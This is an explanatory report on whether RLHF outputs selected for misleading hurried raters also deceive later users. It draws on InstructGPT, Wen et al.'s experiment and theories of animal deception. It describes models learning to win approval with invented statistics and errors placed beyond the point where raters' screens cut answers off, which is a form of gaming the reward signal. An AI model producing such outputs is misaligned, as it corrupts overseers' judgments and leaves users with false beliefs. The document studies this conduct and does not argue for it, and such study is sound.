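# Whether model outputs selected for misleading raters also deceive later users

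## Who judges a model's outputs in training and who reads them later

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its outputs by people called raters. Developers use these judgments to make the model produce more of what raters approve, then release it to users, most of whom were never raters. Raters make mistakes, so an output can win approval by giving them a false belief, and training then makes similar outputs more common. Biologists and some philosophers speak of deception even where the deceiver has no intentions. For example, females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that come. If deception needs no intention, a language model's outputs might deceive too. It is then unclear whom they deceive, because the raters misled in training and the users who read the outputs later are mostly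 different people.

### An invented statistic and an outdated deadline

Suppose a model answers questions about long reports, and someone asks whether a retraining scheme for dock workers paid for itself. According to the report, it did not. The model answers that it did and cites a 23 percent return in the second year, a figure that appears nowhere in the report. Raters have three minutes per answer, which is too little time to read the whole report. A precise number makes an answer look as if it is based on a careful reading, so they tend to approve answers of this type. Suppose also that the raters would have marked this answer wrong if they had known the number was invented.

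The dock-workers case is made up, but it closely resembles an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and to argue for their answers. One trained model defended a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and the person judging it cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In the experiment, the three-minute limit applied to study participants recruited after training to judge outputs, while in the dock-workers case it applies to the raters.

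After release, three receivers get such an answer. A hurried reader believes it, but an expert in labour economics does not, because she knows that no scheme of this kind has come near 23 percent. A program that extracts figures from text copies the number into a database, where it misleads nobody until somebody looks it up.

An answer can also mislead users without having been selected for misleading raters. For example, a model might give 30 April as the deadline for filing a tax return, and raters approve the answer after checking that the date is correct. Some months after release, the legislature moves the deadline to 31 March, but the model still gives 30 April and a user files late. Like the hurried reader, this user has a false belief because of the model's output. But training favoured the answer because it was true, not because it caused false beliefs, so calling it deceptive would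 mean calling an outdated railway timetable deceptive too.

### From comparisons to a released model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of models. The method it describes is still the standard way to explain RLHF, and its details determine who sees which outputs.

In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers but did not yet judge any outputs. The developers then trained GPT-3, an earlier model, to imitate these examples on some 13,000 prompts, which produced the starting model.

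For each of about 33,000 prompts, the developers sampled between four and nine outputs and had a rater rank them, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. To limit costs, a single rater judged most comparisons. Where several raters judged the same ones, they agreed about 73 percent of the time. Most of the outputs came from models trained only by imitation, and a smaller share came from models that had already gone through the later steps. Raters therefore saw mainly the writing of an early model, which users never see. Many prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the raters had to guess what those customers wanted and could not see where anyone would eventually read the answer. When the criteria for a good answer conflicted, the developers put helpfulness first during training, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

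**Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons.** A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

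Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights so that it gives high probability to the raters' choices. For each pair of outputs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice.

Suppose that A is the answer with the invented 23 percent, B is a correct answer without any figure, and raters prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. Scores of 2.10 and 1.00 fit, as do 0.10 and −1.00, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model receives the outputs and the raters' choices, and no person reads anything new in this step. Whether it makes sense to speak of misleading the reward model is a separate question.

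**The developers optimise the model against the scores.** They now let the model write answers to new prompts and change its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scores are a poor guide once the model's writing has moved far from what raters compared, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

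Here π is the model in training, π_ref the starting model, x a prompt and y an output. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how strongly training penalises that divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

A case with only two possible answers shows how much depends on β. Let q be the probability of answer A before training and p its probability afterwards. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

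$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the answer with the invented figure one time in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9. That answer lost one comparison in four, so training with β = 1 multiplies its odds by 3, and the model then gives it 25 percent of the time. With β = 0.5 the odds are multiplied by 9 and the share is 50 percent. With β = 0.25 they are multiplied by 81 and the share is 90 percent.

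Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, without any human labels. The reward model scored the outputs that changed the weights, and no rater read them. Developers can repeat the cycle and collect new comparisons on the improved model, so raters see some of its outputs, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from earlier models.

The developers freeze the weights and release the model. Users then read its outputs, and in the simple case nothing they believe or do changes the model, though some systems also train on user feedback. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and leading models go through many rounds. The extra stages add other training signals, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers, but they don't make the eventual users the raters.

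Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that this process tends to conflate: whether experts without a time limit would judge an output correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. The answer about the dock workers is incorrect, but a person with limited time rates it as correct and the reward model gives it a high score. The optimisation uses only the reward model's score.

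Outputs that raters approve of also appeal to some other people. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters did. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. This is decent evidence that the raters' tastes are not peculiar to them. But the second group came from the same hiring firms and did the same paid job, and the comparison measured what people preferred, not what they came to believe.

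### Functions, and what counts as deceiving

On the historical notion of function, a trait's function is the effect that explains why traits of its type exist. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, introduce this notion with the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why animals have hearts, while thumping does not. The explanation involves natural selection for a biological trait and can involve a designer's intention for an artefact, so a screwdriver has the function of driving screws even if nobody ever uses it.

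The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an item's function as what it was selected for, whether by natural selection or a similar process. Training may be such a process, because the model comes to produce more of the types of output that raters approve. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models? (2025)* argues that human feedback gives fine-tuned models functions of this sort. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the demand for a history of selection. The question of whether outputs selected for misleading raters also deceive later users arises only if training can give outputs functions.

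If selection by raters can give an answer the function of misleading, it does so only when the false belief is what got the answer selected. A heart's thump is not its function, because hearts were selected for pumping blood. The invented figure also has several effects on a rater. It produces a false belief, makes the answer longer, and perhaps makes it livelier to read. If raters had approved such answers for their clear layout, the false belief would be a side effect, like the thump. The example therefore stipulates that raters approved the answers because of the false belief. That is hard to check in real training data, which contain raters' choices but seldom their reasons.

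Functions of this kind belong to types. The answer that the hurried reader sees is new text that no rater approved, so if it has a function, it has it as the latest member of its type. Ouyang and colleagues give an example of how a type can spread in this way. They had told raters to reward modesty about what one knows, and they suspect that raters therefore favoured hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The raters' preferences could explain that reply even if none of them had seen it.

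The same training can also select for true answers. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Raters can catch an invented detail comparatively easily when the source is short and appears next to the answer, but in the dock-workers case the source is long and the raters have three minutes.

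An output misleads someone when it causes a false belief, or a less accurate degree of confidence, for whatever reason. By that standard, the invented statistic and the outdated deadline both mislead. Artiga and Paternotte, however, hold that any definition of deception must distinguish it from error. Their example is tufted capuchin monkeys, some of which give alarm calls when no predator is near, to draw dominant animals away from food. A monkey may also give the call because it mistakes something for a predator. The others flee in both cases, but in the second the caller has made a mistake with a signal that exists because it carried correct information about predators often enough.

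We usually distinguish a person's lies from their mistakes by whether they meant to create a false belief. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) avoids intention because it is hard to attribute to existing AI systems, and perhaps to future ones. It counts an untrue output as deception only if the system benefits from it, and otherwise as an error. Artiga and Paternotte distinguish the two by function. Kenton and colleagues also give a practical reason for separating deception from error. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never remove them all, but developers control what a system benefits from and can try to change that.

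Suppose training made a type of output more common because outputs of that type gave raters false beliefs. The developers then freeze the weights and release the model. It produces another output of that type, and a user who gave no training signal forms a false belief from it. Does the output deceive the user, or only mislead them? There are four possible answers.

- Such outputs deceive users only. Raters saw the writing of earlier models, and the false belief that the trained model's own output causes may first arise in a user.
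- They deceive raters only. The raters' false beliefs explain why the type became common, and the user's false belief explains nothing about it, so it is a by-product like the thump.
- They deceive both. Misleading is what outputs of this type are for, whoever happens to read them.
- They deceive neither. Perhaps training gives outputs no functions, or perhaps the function was to win approval and false belief was one of several ways to get it. The hurried reader is then in the same position as the user who filed late.

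## Definitions of deception that require the sender to gain

Many biologists distinguish deception from error by asking whether the sender of the signal benefits. Searcy and Nowicki (2005) give a definition of this kind in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, which AI researchers later borrowed. They study how natural selection makes animal signals honest or dishonest. They set mental states aside for this purpose because a false alarm call should harm the receiver equally whether or not the caller had any intention.

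### Searcy and Nowicki's conditions

The definition has three conditions. First, a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler. Second, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X. Third, X is false. With an alarm call, Y is the call, X is that a predator is nearby, and the appropriate response is to flee. The capuchins' false alarms over food meet all three conditions.

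Observers infer what Y means from two facts: signalers usually produce Y when X holds, and receivers respond in a way that suits X. The meaning therefore doesn't depend on the signaler's mental state. In the dock-workers case, Y is a precise figure that the model attributes to the report, and X is that the report contains this figure. Precise figures usually have a source, so the rater who approves the answer and the hurried reader who believes it both reasonably assume that this one does too, and both are wrong. Every part of the definition except the benefit to the signaler therefore holds equally for the rater and the user.

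Searcy and Nowicki took the other conditions from a 1986 definition by Mitchell and added the requirement that the signaler benefit. Mitchell had pointed out that without this requirement, the definition could not separate deception from a signaler's mistake. But he was uneasy about the notion of benefit, which he thought people carry over from human affairs. Searcy and Nowicki reply that it has a plain meaning for an evolutionary biologist: an action benefits an animal if it increases the representation of the animal's genes in later generations. They call a signal an error if it fails to match the facts and the signaler gains nothing from the mismatch.

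Definitions that require the sender to gain tend not to count silence as deception. Suppose an animal calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays quiet about smaller finds. Other animals would benefit from hearing about the small finds too, but the call still signals a large find, so the quiet animal has broken no convention.

### Skyrms's measure

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this approach a mathematical form in his 2010 book on signals. If m is a signal and q a state of the world, the information that m carries about q is

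$$I(m,q)=\log_2\frac{P(q\mid m)}{P(q)}$$

where P(q) is the probability of q before the signal and P(q|m) its probability afterwards. The result is in bits. One bit means that the signal doubled the probability of q, and minus one bit means that it halved it.

Let q be the true state, in which the dock-workers answer is wrong. If a reader gives q a probability of 0.4 before seeing the invented statistic and 0.1 after seeing it, then I = log₂(0.1/0.4) = −2 bits. The statistic has misled the reader, even if some doubt remains. The result is the same for a rater who makes this shift during training and a user who makes it a year later. If only one of them is deceived, the benefit condition has to account for the difference.

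In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis report that Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". Skyrms compares each party's payoff with what it would have been had the receiver known the true state. A model gains from a rater's ignorance if the rater would have marked its answer wrong on knowing that a statistic in it was invented. Once the model's weights are frozen, whether a user knows this makes no difference to the model.

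Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think Skyrms got the details wrong. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and you turn over the third cup, which is empty. The probability for each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so Skyrms would say the evidence misled you, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate.

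Surprisingly, this means that a predator firefly's flash can stop being deceptive once its prey adapt. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives the example of a firefly entering an area that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. As long as only mates flash, a flash means a mate. When the first predator copies the signal, the approaching firefly's probability for a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, which is as misleading as a signal can be. Later the prey adapt, and a flash comes to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then raises the probability of the true state, that a predator is there, from 1/6 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash, though sneaky, no longer deceives.

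The dock-workers case avoids the dispute about cups because it has only two states. If the reader's probability for the true state falls, their probability for the false one rises, and they are worse off on any measure. But the example assumes a reader who hasn't adapted. Someone who knew how often models invent such statistics would not lower their probability to 0.1.

Skyrms's requirement that deception come at the receiver's expense matters less. Fallis and Lewis would drop it, because people tell white lies for the listener's good and because the sender's gain, not the receiver's loss, explains why the sender sends the signal. If misleading signals benefit the sender, a process such as natural selection reinforces them, so the receiver's false belief is not an accident.

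However, not every gain has this effect. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, which is a benefit by Skyrms's comparison. But another signal, which carries no information, would bring 12, and the average over the signals the sender uses in that state is 4.5. Selection that favours above-average signals would therefore make the misleading one rarer. Similarly, in training, an answer with an invented statistic might score higher than a frank admission that the scheme lost money and still become rarer, because a vague answer scores higher than either.

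### What counts as a benefit to an AI system

A language model has no genes, so applying these definitions to it requires a substitute for fitness. Kenton and colleagues adopt Searcy and Nowicki's definition but include withheld signals, because people want cooperation from an AI system in a way that rival animals do not expect it from each other. They suggest that benefit could mean success by the training objective, such as lower loss or higher reward, which developers can measure far more easily than biologists can measure fitness. It could also mean success by a "mesa-objective", a goal that the trained model itself pursues and that may differ from the training objective. Researchers would infer such a goal from how the model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

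If benefit means reward, the definition can count what looks like a mere mistake as deception, even within training. A rater might approve a wrong filing deadline because her tax guide is out of date. Her approval raises the reward and would be appropriate if the date were right, so by the definition the model has deceived her. Skyrms's comparison doesn't exclude this case, since a rater who knew the correct date would have rejected the answer. Reward follows approval, so any error that raters miss brings a gain. Skyrms's requirement that the sender mislead systematically might exclude isolated slips, but that depends heavily on what "systematically" means.

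*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth", which replaces the requirement that the sender benefit. A system without beliefs or goals can meet this definition if it regularly produces false beliefs because it optimises for something else, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating text. The definition covers chatbots that agree with whoever is talking to them. It also covers models that repeat the common belief that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, though many people would call that copying a mistake. The invented statistic probably deceives the hurried reader under this definition, because training optimised for approval and the resulting pattern of behaviour continues after release. The definition does not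 require the reader herself to contribute to the outcome.

A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), again requires the signaler to gain, but more loosely. The receiver's action must bring the signaler an "actual or potential" gain in utility, which can be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect. The survey's formal definition also compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's belief rather than with the facts. That fits badly with its aim of avoiding claims about mental states, since someone would have to establish what the model believed about the dock workers.

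Such a broad notion of gain could classify most hallucinations as deception, so Chen and colleagues add tests to prevent this. A model that makes up a citation because it lacks the real one has made an error, even if the citation pleases a user. A falsehood counts as deception when it has three observable features: the model produces it more often when it is more useful to the model, it recurs in similar contexts, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do.

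Benefit can also come from the prompt. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play two-player games for points and tell the other player which move they had chosen or would choose. A false message counted as deception if it would help the model win points from a player who believed it. The models generally sent more false messages when these could win them points. The games did not train the models, so a model with frozen weights can benefit in this way. This doesn't make the dock-workers answer deceptive, though, because the user asked whether the scheme had paid for itself, and a false answer does not serve that instruction.

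Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, regards Park and colleagues' definition as a behavioural baseline, useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular output. Suppose a machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deception, but the denial has nothing to do with any advantage. To test whether advantage matters, Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never took place protects nothing. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects its choice.

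### The frozen-weights argument

If an output deceives a receiver only when the sender gains from that receiver's response, one can argue that a released model does not deceive its users. A model gains when it receives reward. The rater's approval raised its reward during training, but users' responses earn it none once its weights are frozen. So the output deceives the rater but only misleads the user, which Searcy and Nowicki would call an error.

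This matters because the benefit condition was meant to explain why misleading signals keep being sent, and users' responses don't explain that. If a million users believe the 23 percent figure, the model is exactly as likely to produce it again as if they had all rejected it.

Still, the argument strangely makes deception depend on what happens after the conversation. If the developer stores the hurried reader's conversation and uses her approval in training six months later, the model gains from her false belief and therefore deceived her, but if the record is lost before then, it did not. A defender of the argument could accept this result because gains in biology often come late too. A firefly, for example, gains from a meal only when she reproduces. But the hurried reader could then know everything about the model, the answer and her own state of mind and still not know whether the model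 had deceived her.

Under these definitions, the answer deceives a later user only if some gain to the sender remains after release. There are several candidates for that gain, and all of them can be tested on the user who filed her taxes late because of an outdated deadline. An account that counts the answer she got as deceptive fails to separate deception from error, which the benefit condition was supposed to do.

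**The output would have been rewarded.** If the hurried reader had been a rater, she would have approved the answer, which would have raised the reward. Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires only this kind of potential gain. But the late filer also believed what she read and would have approved it too. The same is true of anyone who believes a false output, so deception would include every error that readers fail to notice. A more careful rater in the late filer's place would look up the current law, but a rater that careful would also look for the 23 percent figure in the report and reject the hurried reader's answer.

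Chen and colleagues' three tests are stricter but exclude fewer cases than one might hope. The model repeats the old deadline whenever somebody asks for the date, and this changes what people believe and do. It might fail only the test of usefulness. A model with frozen weights cannot learn from users which falsehoods benefit it, though it might produce more falsehoods in contexts where they would. If it does, that sensitivity to context is the main reason to call the outputs deceptive, and the potential benefit adds little.

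**The model has an objective of its own.** Suppose training left the model with the goal of being believed. A user's belief then serves that goal even though no weights change, just as a chess program can win games after its training has ended. On this view, the argument was wrong to equate gain with reward. This reply is hard to answer if the model has such a goal, but that is difficult to show. Inferring the goal from the misleading outputs and then using it to show that those outputs benefit the model would be circular.

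Better evidence would come from changing whether misleading someone can achieve anything. In one condition of Taylor and Bergen's experiment, the other player had already moved when the model sent its message, so a false message could no longer influence the move. Similarly, one could give some readers a searchable copy of the dock-workers report, tell the model which readers have it, and see whether the model invents fewer statistics for those readers. Shkolnikov would add that such a pattern might still come from training, just as a person can read out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. That matters if the question is whether the model came up with the strategy independently, but it matters less on Kenton and colleagues' reading, which allows one to infer the objective from behaviour.

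Even good evidence that the model has a goal of being believed would not settle the matter. The late filer also believed the model, and her belief served that goal just as much as the hurried reader's did, so the outdated deadline would count as deceptive too. Her case would be excluded if the goal were to cause *false* beliefs. But raters approve true answers as well as convincing false ones, so it is hard to see why ordinary training on their judgments would produce that goal.

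Chen and colleagues mention continued usage and positive evaluations as benefits that a model may get from users' false beliefs, and they note that usage figures can influence deployment. This would give a model something like fitness without any change in its weights, because developers run popular models on more machines and keep them in service longer.

It's doubtful how much the invented statistic contributes to this gain. If the hurried reader uses the model only once, she adds the same amount to the usage figures whether or not she believes the answer. To establish a gain, one would have to show that users return more often after convincing falsehoods than after honest answers. This may be true of flattery, but invented statistics can embarrass the people who repeat them. Where false beliefs do keep users loyal, unnoticed errors will too. Under this definition, the outdated deadline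 deceives a taxpayer who files late, escapes a penalty and remains a satisfied customer, but not one who is fined and cancels her subscription. Publishers of outdated railway timetables would likewise be deceiving the passengers who happened to avoid any trouble. The definition also makes deception depend on how people run the model. A copy on a private laptop that reports no usage would deceive nobody, even if it gave the same answers word for word.

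**The gain should be assessed for the type of output, not for each instance.** A *Photuris* female that has laid her last eggs and lures one more male still seems to deceive him, since she uses the same flash that fed her all summer. But the meal adds nothing to her fitness, so on a literal reading of Searcy and Nowicki her flash is an error. Selection reinforces a way of signaling through its results over many occasions, some of which bring no gain. Fallis and Lewis already look beyond the single signal by counting benefits to the sender's genes, including those carried by relatives, and by considering whether selection reinforces a whole strategy. Language models require a similar allowance even when raters are the ones misled, because InstructGPT earned reward from approval that raters had mostly given to earlier models' outputs.

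If the gain belongs to the type of output, we have to decide which exchanges to count. In a hypothetical case, raters read 1,000 answers with made-up statistics during training and approve 800 of them because they believe the statistics. After release, users read another 99,000 such answers, and their responses do not affect the model.

| Exchanges counted | Answers with a made-up statistic | Answers where a false belief brought a gain | Share |
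|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training only | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| After release only | 99,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Both | 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% |

The sender's gain is clearly systematic if we count only training exchanges, but there is none in released exchanges. If we count both, the answer depends on whether "systematic" means that the sender gains in most cases or on average. The share of all exchanges in which the sender gains also falls as more people read these answers, reaching 0.08 percent after a million readings. It would be odd if an output became less deceptive because more people had read it, which is a good reason to count only the exchanges that shaped the model.

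But then the user's response no longer has to benefit anyone, because the condition requires only that responses like it benefited the sender in the past. We also have to say which type the output belongs to. The dock-workers answer is both an answer with an invented statistic and an answer that states something precise. Raters approved many precise answers, including the one that gave 30 April as the filing deadline. If precise answers are the relevant type, the late filer was deceived after all. To exclude her, we have to say that the relevant type is the one that became common *because* it gave raters false beliefs. The history of the type then determines whether an output is deceptive, and some philosophers drop the benefit condition altogether and define deception by its function.

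## Definitions of deception that require only a function of misleading

People sometimes harm themselves by deceiving others. Artiga and Paternotte cite a 2011 study by Erat and Gneezy in which some participants told lies that hurt them slightly and helped someone else considerably. A spiteful person may also spread a damaging rumour even though he will become known as a gossip. If these are cases of deception, then deception does not require the sender to benefit, so Artiga and Paternotte drop that condition.

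Artiga and Paternotte found no animal that harms itself by deceiving, so they made up examples. In one, a mutation lets a few monkeys detect an elusive predator, and they warn the others with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that suits the wrong predator but is still better than staying put, while the caller makes itself easier to find. Artiga and Paternotte doubt the objection that the call has come to mean either predator, because the way the others flee is not adapted to the new one.

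*Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) describes a real case in southern pied babblers. Adults make a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn within two weeks to beg at the sound. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr without food in the minutes after an alarm call, and the fledglings follow them away from the predator. The fledglings benefit from their mistake, so this is good evidence that deception need not harm the receiver. It is weaker evidence against requiring a benefit to the sender, because Searcy and Nowicki measure benefit by the spread of an animal's genes, and the adults mostly save their own relatives.

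### Artiga and Paternotte's two definitions

According to their 2018 definition, a state is deceptive if and only if:

1. it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping a particular piece of information from them, and
2. it does misinform someone.

A state can be a signal, a shape or a colour. A stick insect's shape and colour lead a bird to take it for a twig, though the insect sends no signal. Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had the function of misleading because he intended it to mislead, and he deceived the people who believed him. The second condition reflects how we use the verb "deceive", since you can't deceive someone who ends up believing nothing false, just as you can't convince someone who keeps their old opinion.

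Traits usually spread because they benefit their bearers, so biologists can still reasonably treat a sender's gain from a false signal as evidence of deception. But they no longer have to find a gain in each exchange.

Selection need not have lasted long either. Artiga and Paternotte accept selection in the recent past, because deceivers and their victims adapt to each other and few tricks stay the same for many generations. Training is therefore not obviously too brief to create functions. But some selection must have taken place. If a mutation suddenly made part of a population misuse a signal, Artiga and Paternotte would call this a collective error rather than deception, because the misuse did not spread by misleading anyone.

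Birch objected that the 2018 definition is too broad. Suppose an animal has only one call for two predators. The call is useful to the group, but it also raises the probability that the absent predator is present. On Skyrms's understanding of misinformation, the call then has the function of misinforming, even though the caller has no more specific call to use.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply with a stricter definition, under which a state is deceptive if and only if it has the function of causing a false representation in the receiver by being a partial copy of something else. A representation is anything that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, so it need not be a belief. Biologists call the thing copied the "model", but this report calls it the "original" to avoid confusion with language models.

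The original being copied need not exist. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake, but not like any particular species, and a new lie copies what an honest person would say, even if nobody has ever said it. The 23 percent figure fits this description well, because it copies the answer someone would give if they had found such a figure in the report.

The revision matters for answers that leave things out. Suppose training favours answers that don't mention the retraining scheme's losses. Keeping the losses from readers could be enough for deception under the 2018 definition, but the later one requires the answer to produce or maintain a false representation. Under the later definition, the answer might still deceive a reader who already assumed the scheme made money, because it leaves her belief uncorrected, but it would not deceive a reader who had no opinion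 before or after reading it.

### The snake that plays dead

Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, applies the functional approach to people as well as animals. His main biological example is the western hog-nosed snake. Faced with a predator, it first behaves aggressively. If that fails, it convulses, rolls onto its back and lies there with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. Krstić counts this as deception because it meets four conditions:

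1. Playing dead has a certain result, deterring predators, in a certain context, the presence of predators.
2. In that context, it produces the result by misleading.
3. Misleading is its function in that context.
4. Because it has this function, it contributes to misleading someone.

The last two conditions are each necessary for deception and together sufficient. The result explains how the behaviour acquired its function, and Krstić takes a trait's function to be its nearest effect. A predator that believes the snake is dead and eats it anyway has therefore been deceived, although the snake gained nothing.

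Playing dead evolved in snakes because it deterred predators, but it can also mislead animals that don't eat snakes. Krstić counts those animals as deceived too, because the behavior's function is to mislead, whoever the target is. When a passing deer takes the snake for dead, that is therefore neither an accident nor a mistake on the snake's part. Similarly, he says, a politician who lies on national television hopes to mislead someone, no matter whom.

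The case of the deer matters a great deal for the question about later users, but it is less secure than the rest of the example. Krstić's verdict that the deer is deceived follows from his view of the function. Someone who thinks the function is to mislead *predators* will say that the deer's false belief is an accident. Ordinary usage seems to support Krstić, since most people would say that the snake fooled the deer, but people also use the word "fooled" fairly loosely.

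Krstić considers the functional definition the best current theory of deception. Definitions based on signals exclude deceivers that send no signals, and a rival approach based on manipulation still lacks a satisfactory definition of manipulation.

### From raters to users

These philosophers write about animals and people, but their definitions suggest an argument about language models:

1. Outputs of a certain type became more common in training because they gave raters false beliefs.
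2. If selection makes a type more common because of one of its effects, producing that effect is a function of the type.
3. Training on raters' judgments is a process of selection, so outputs of this type have the function of misleading.
4. A new output of the type has this function too, even after the developers freeze the weights.
5. The function is to mislead, not to mislead raters in particular.
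6. An output deceives anyone whom it misleads by performing this function.
7. The new output misleads a user in this way.
8. Therefore, it deceives the user.

The argument doesn't depend on how the user's response affects the model. Freezing the weights stops future selection, but it doesn't change why a type of output became common. Krstić explicitly allows functions to come from processes comparable to natural selection, which helps support the third premise, but whether training is comparable enough is still disputed. The first premise is true of the dock-workers answer only because the example stipulates it.

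The answer deceives the hurried reader, who believes the figure because it looks as if it came from the report, but not the expert, who believes nothing false. One can still call the answer deceptive under the 2023 definition, just as playing dead is a deceptive display even when the predator has seen it before. The program that copies the figure into a database has no beliefs. But if an analyst finds the number there a year later and trusts it because it is precise, the answer deceives her, even if she doesn't know that a language model produced it.

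The argument doesn't apply to the user who filed her taxes late. The answer with the old deadline became common because it was true at the time, so the first premise fails. She is like someone who learns from a sincere but confused friend that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is Krstić's example of misleading by mistake. The attempts to find a gain after release all had trouble distinguishing her case from the hurried reader's, but a functional definition distinguishes them by why each answer became common.

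However, it has the odd consequence that the first raters were not deceived. In the first round of training, they read outputs from a model that had only learned to imitate examples, so nothing had yet selected invented statistics for misleading anyone. By the reasoning about the sudden mutation, these outputs misled the raters without deceiving them, and the raters' approval then gave invented statistics the function of misleading. If there is only one round, the outputs deceive only users, which is the opposite of what the frozen-weights argument implied. With more rounds, they also deceive the later raters. The first male that a *Photuris* female ever lured was likewise misled but not deceived, which makes the consequence for raters less strange.

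### How specific the function is

The function of these outputs may be only to mislead raters who have three minutes, which is narrower than the argument requires. Functions can have specific targets. A farmer builds a scarecrow to fool crows, and if a short-sighted neighbour waves at it, we may hesitate to say that it deceived him.

But the farmer can intend to mislead crows in particular, while selection can't target a particular audience. Selection favours whatever works, so to identify an output's function, we have to ask which facts about the raters led them to approve it. The raters have a contract and a time limit, but the precise figure helped win their approval only because they habitually assume that such figures have sources. Other people with that habit would have approved the same answers without a contract. This reply fits a 2014 definition by the philosopher Livingstone Smith,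 which Krstić quotes but rejects as a general account. On that definition, a deceptive trait has the purpose of making some capacity of the victim misrepresent the world, and raters and users judge figures with much the same capacities.

The time limit also mattered, because raters with an hour to spare would have looked in the report. But the limit seems to be a condition under which the trick works, not part of its function. Artiga and Paternotte mention a viper whose tail looks roughly like a spider, which is enough to lure birds that don't look closely. If a bird looked for longer than usual and was still lured, the tail would have deceived that bird too. Likewise, the trick can deceive a user who has the whole afternoon free but still doesn't open the report.

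Other features work only because of how raters do their job. Suppose raters' screens cut answers off after 300 words, and training moves the errors past that point. Raters approve these answers because they falsely believe that the whole answer contains no serious errors. A user then reads all of it and believes one of the errors. The placement that misled the raters didn't cause her false belief, since she would have believed the same error in the first paragraph. Her belief doesn't result from the answer performing its function, so the answer misleads her without deceiving her.

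Showing that a model learned to mislead raters is therefore not enough to show that it deceives users. Each feature of the output has to be assessed separately. The invented statistic counts as deceiving users under these definitions because it exploits a habit that hurried readers share with raters. The hidden errors may do just as much damage, but they don't count.

### Whether release is a new context

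Krstić's conditions mention a context, which might seem to restrict the function to training. Playing dead in front of a bear has the function of misleading, but playing dead on stage does not. For a snake that plays dead, the context is the presence of predators. If the context for a model is rating, its invented statistics no longer have the function of misleading after release, because no raters are present.

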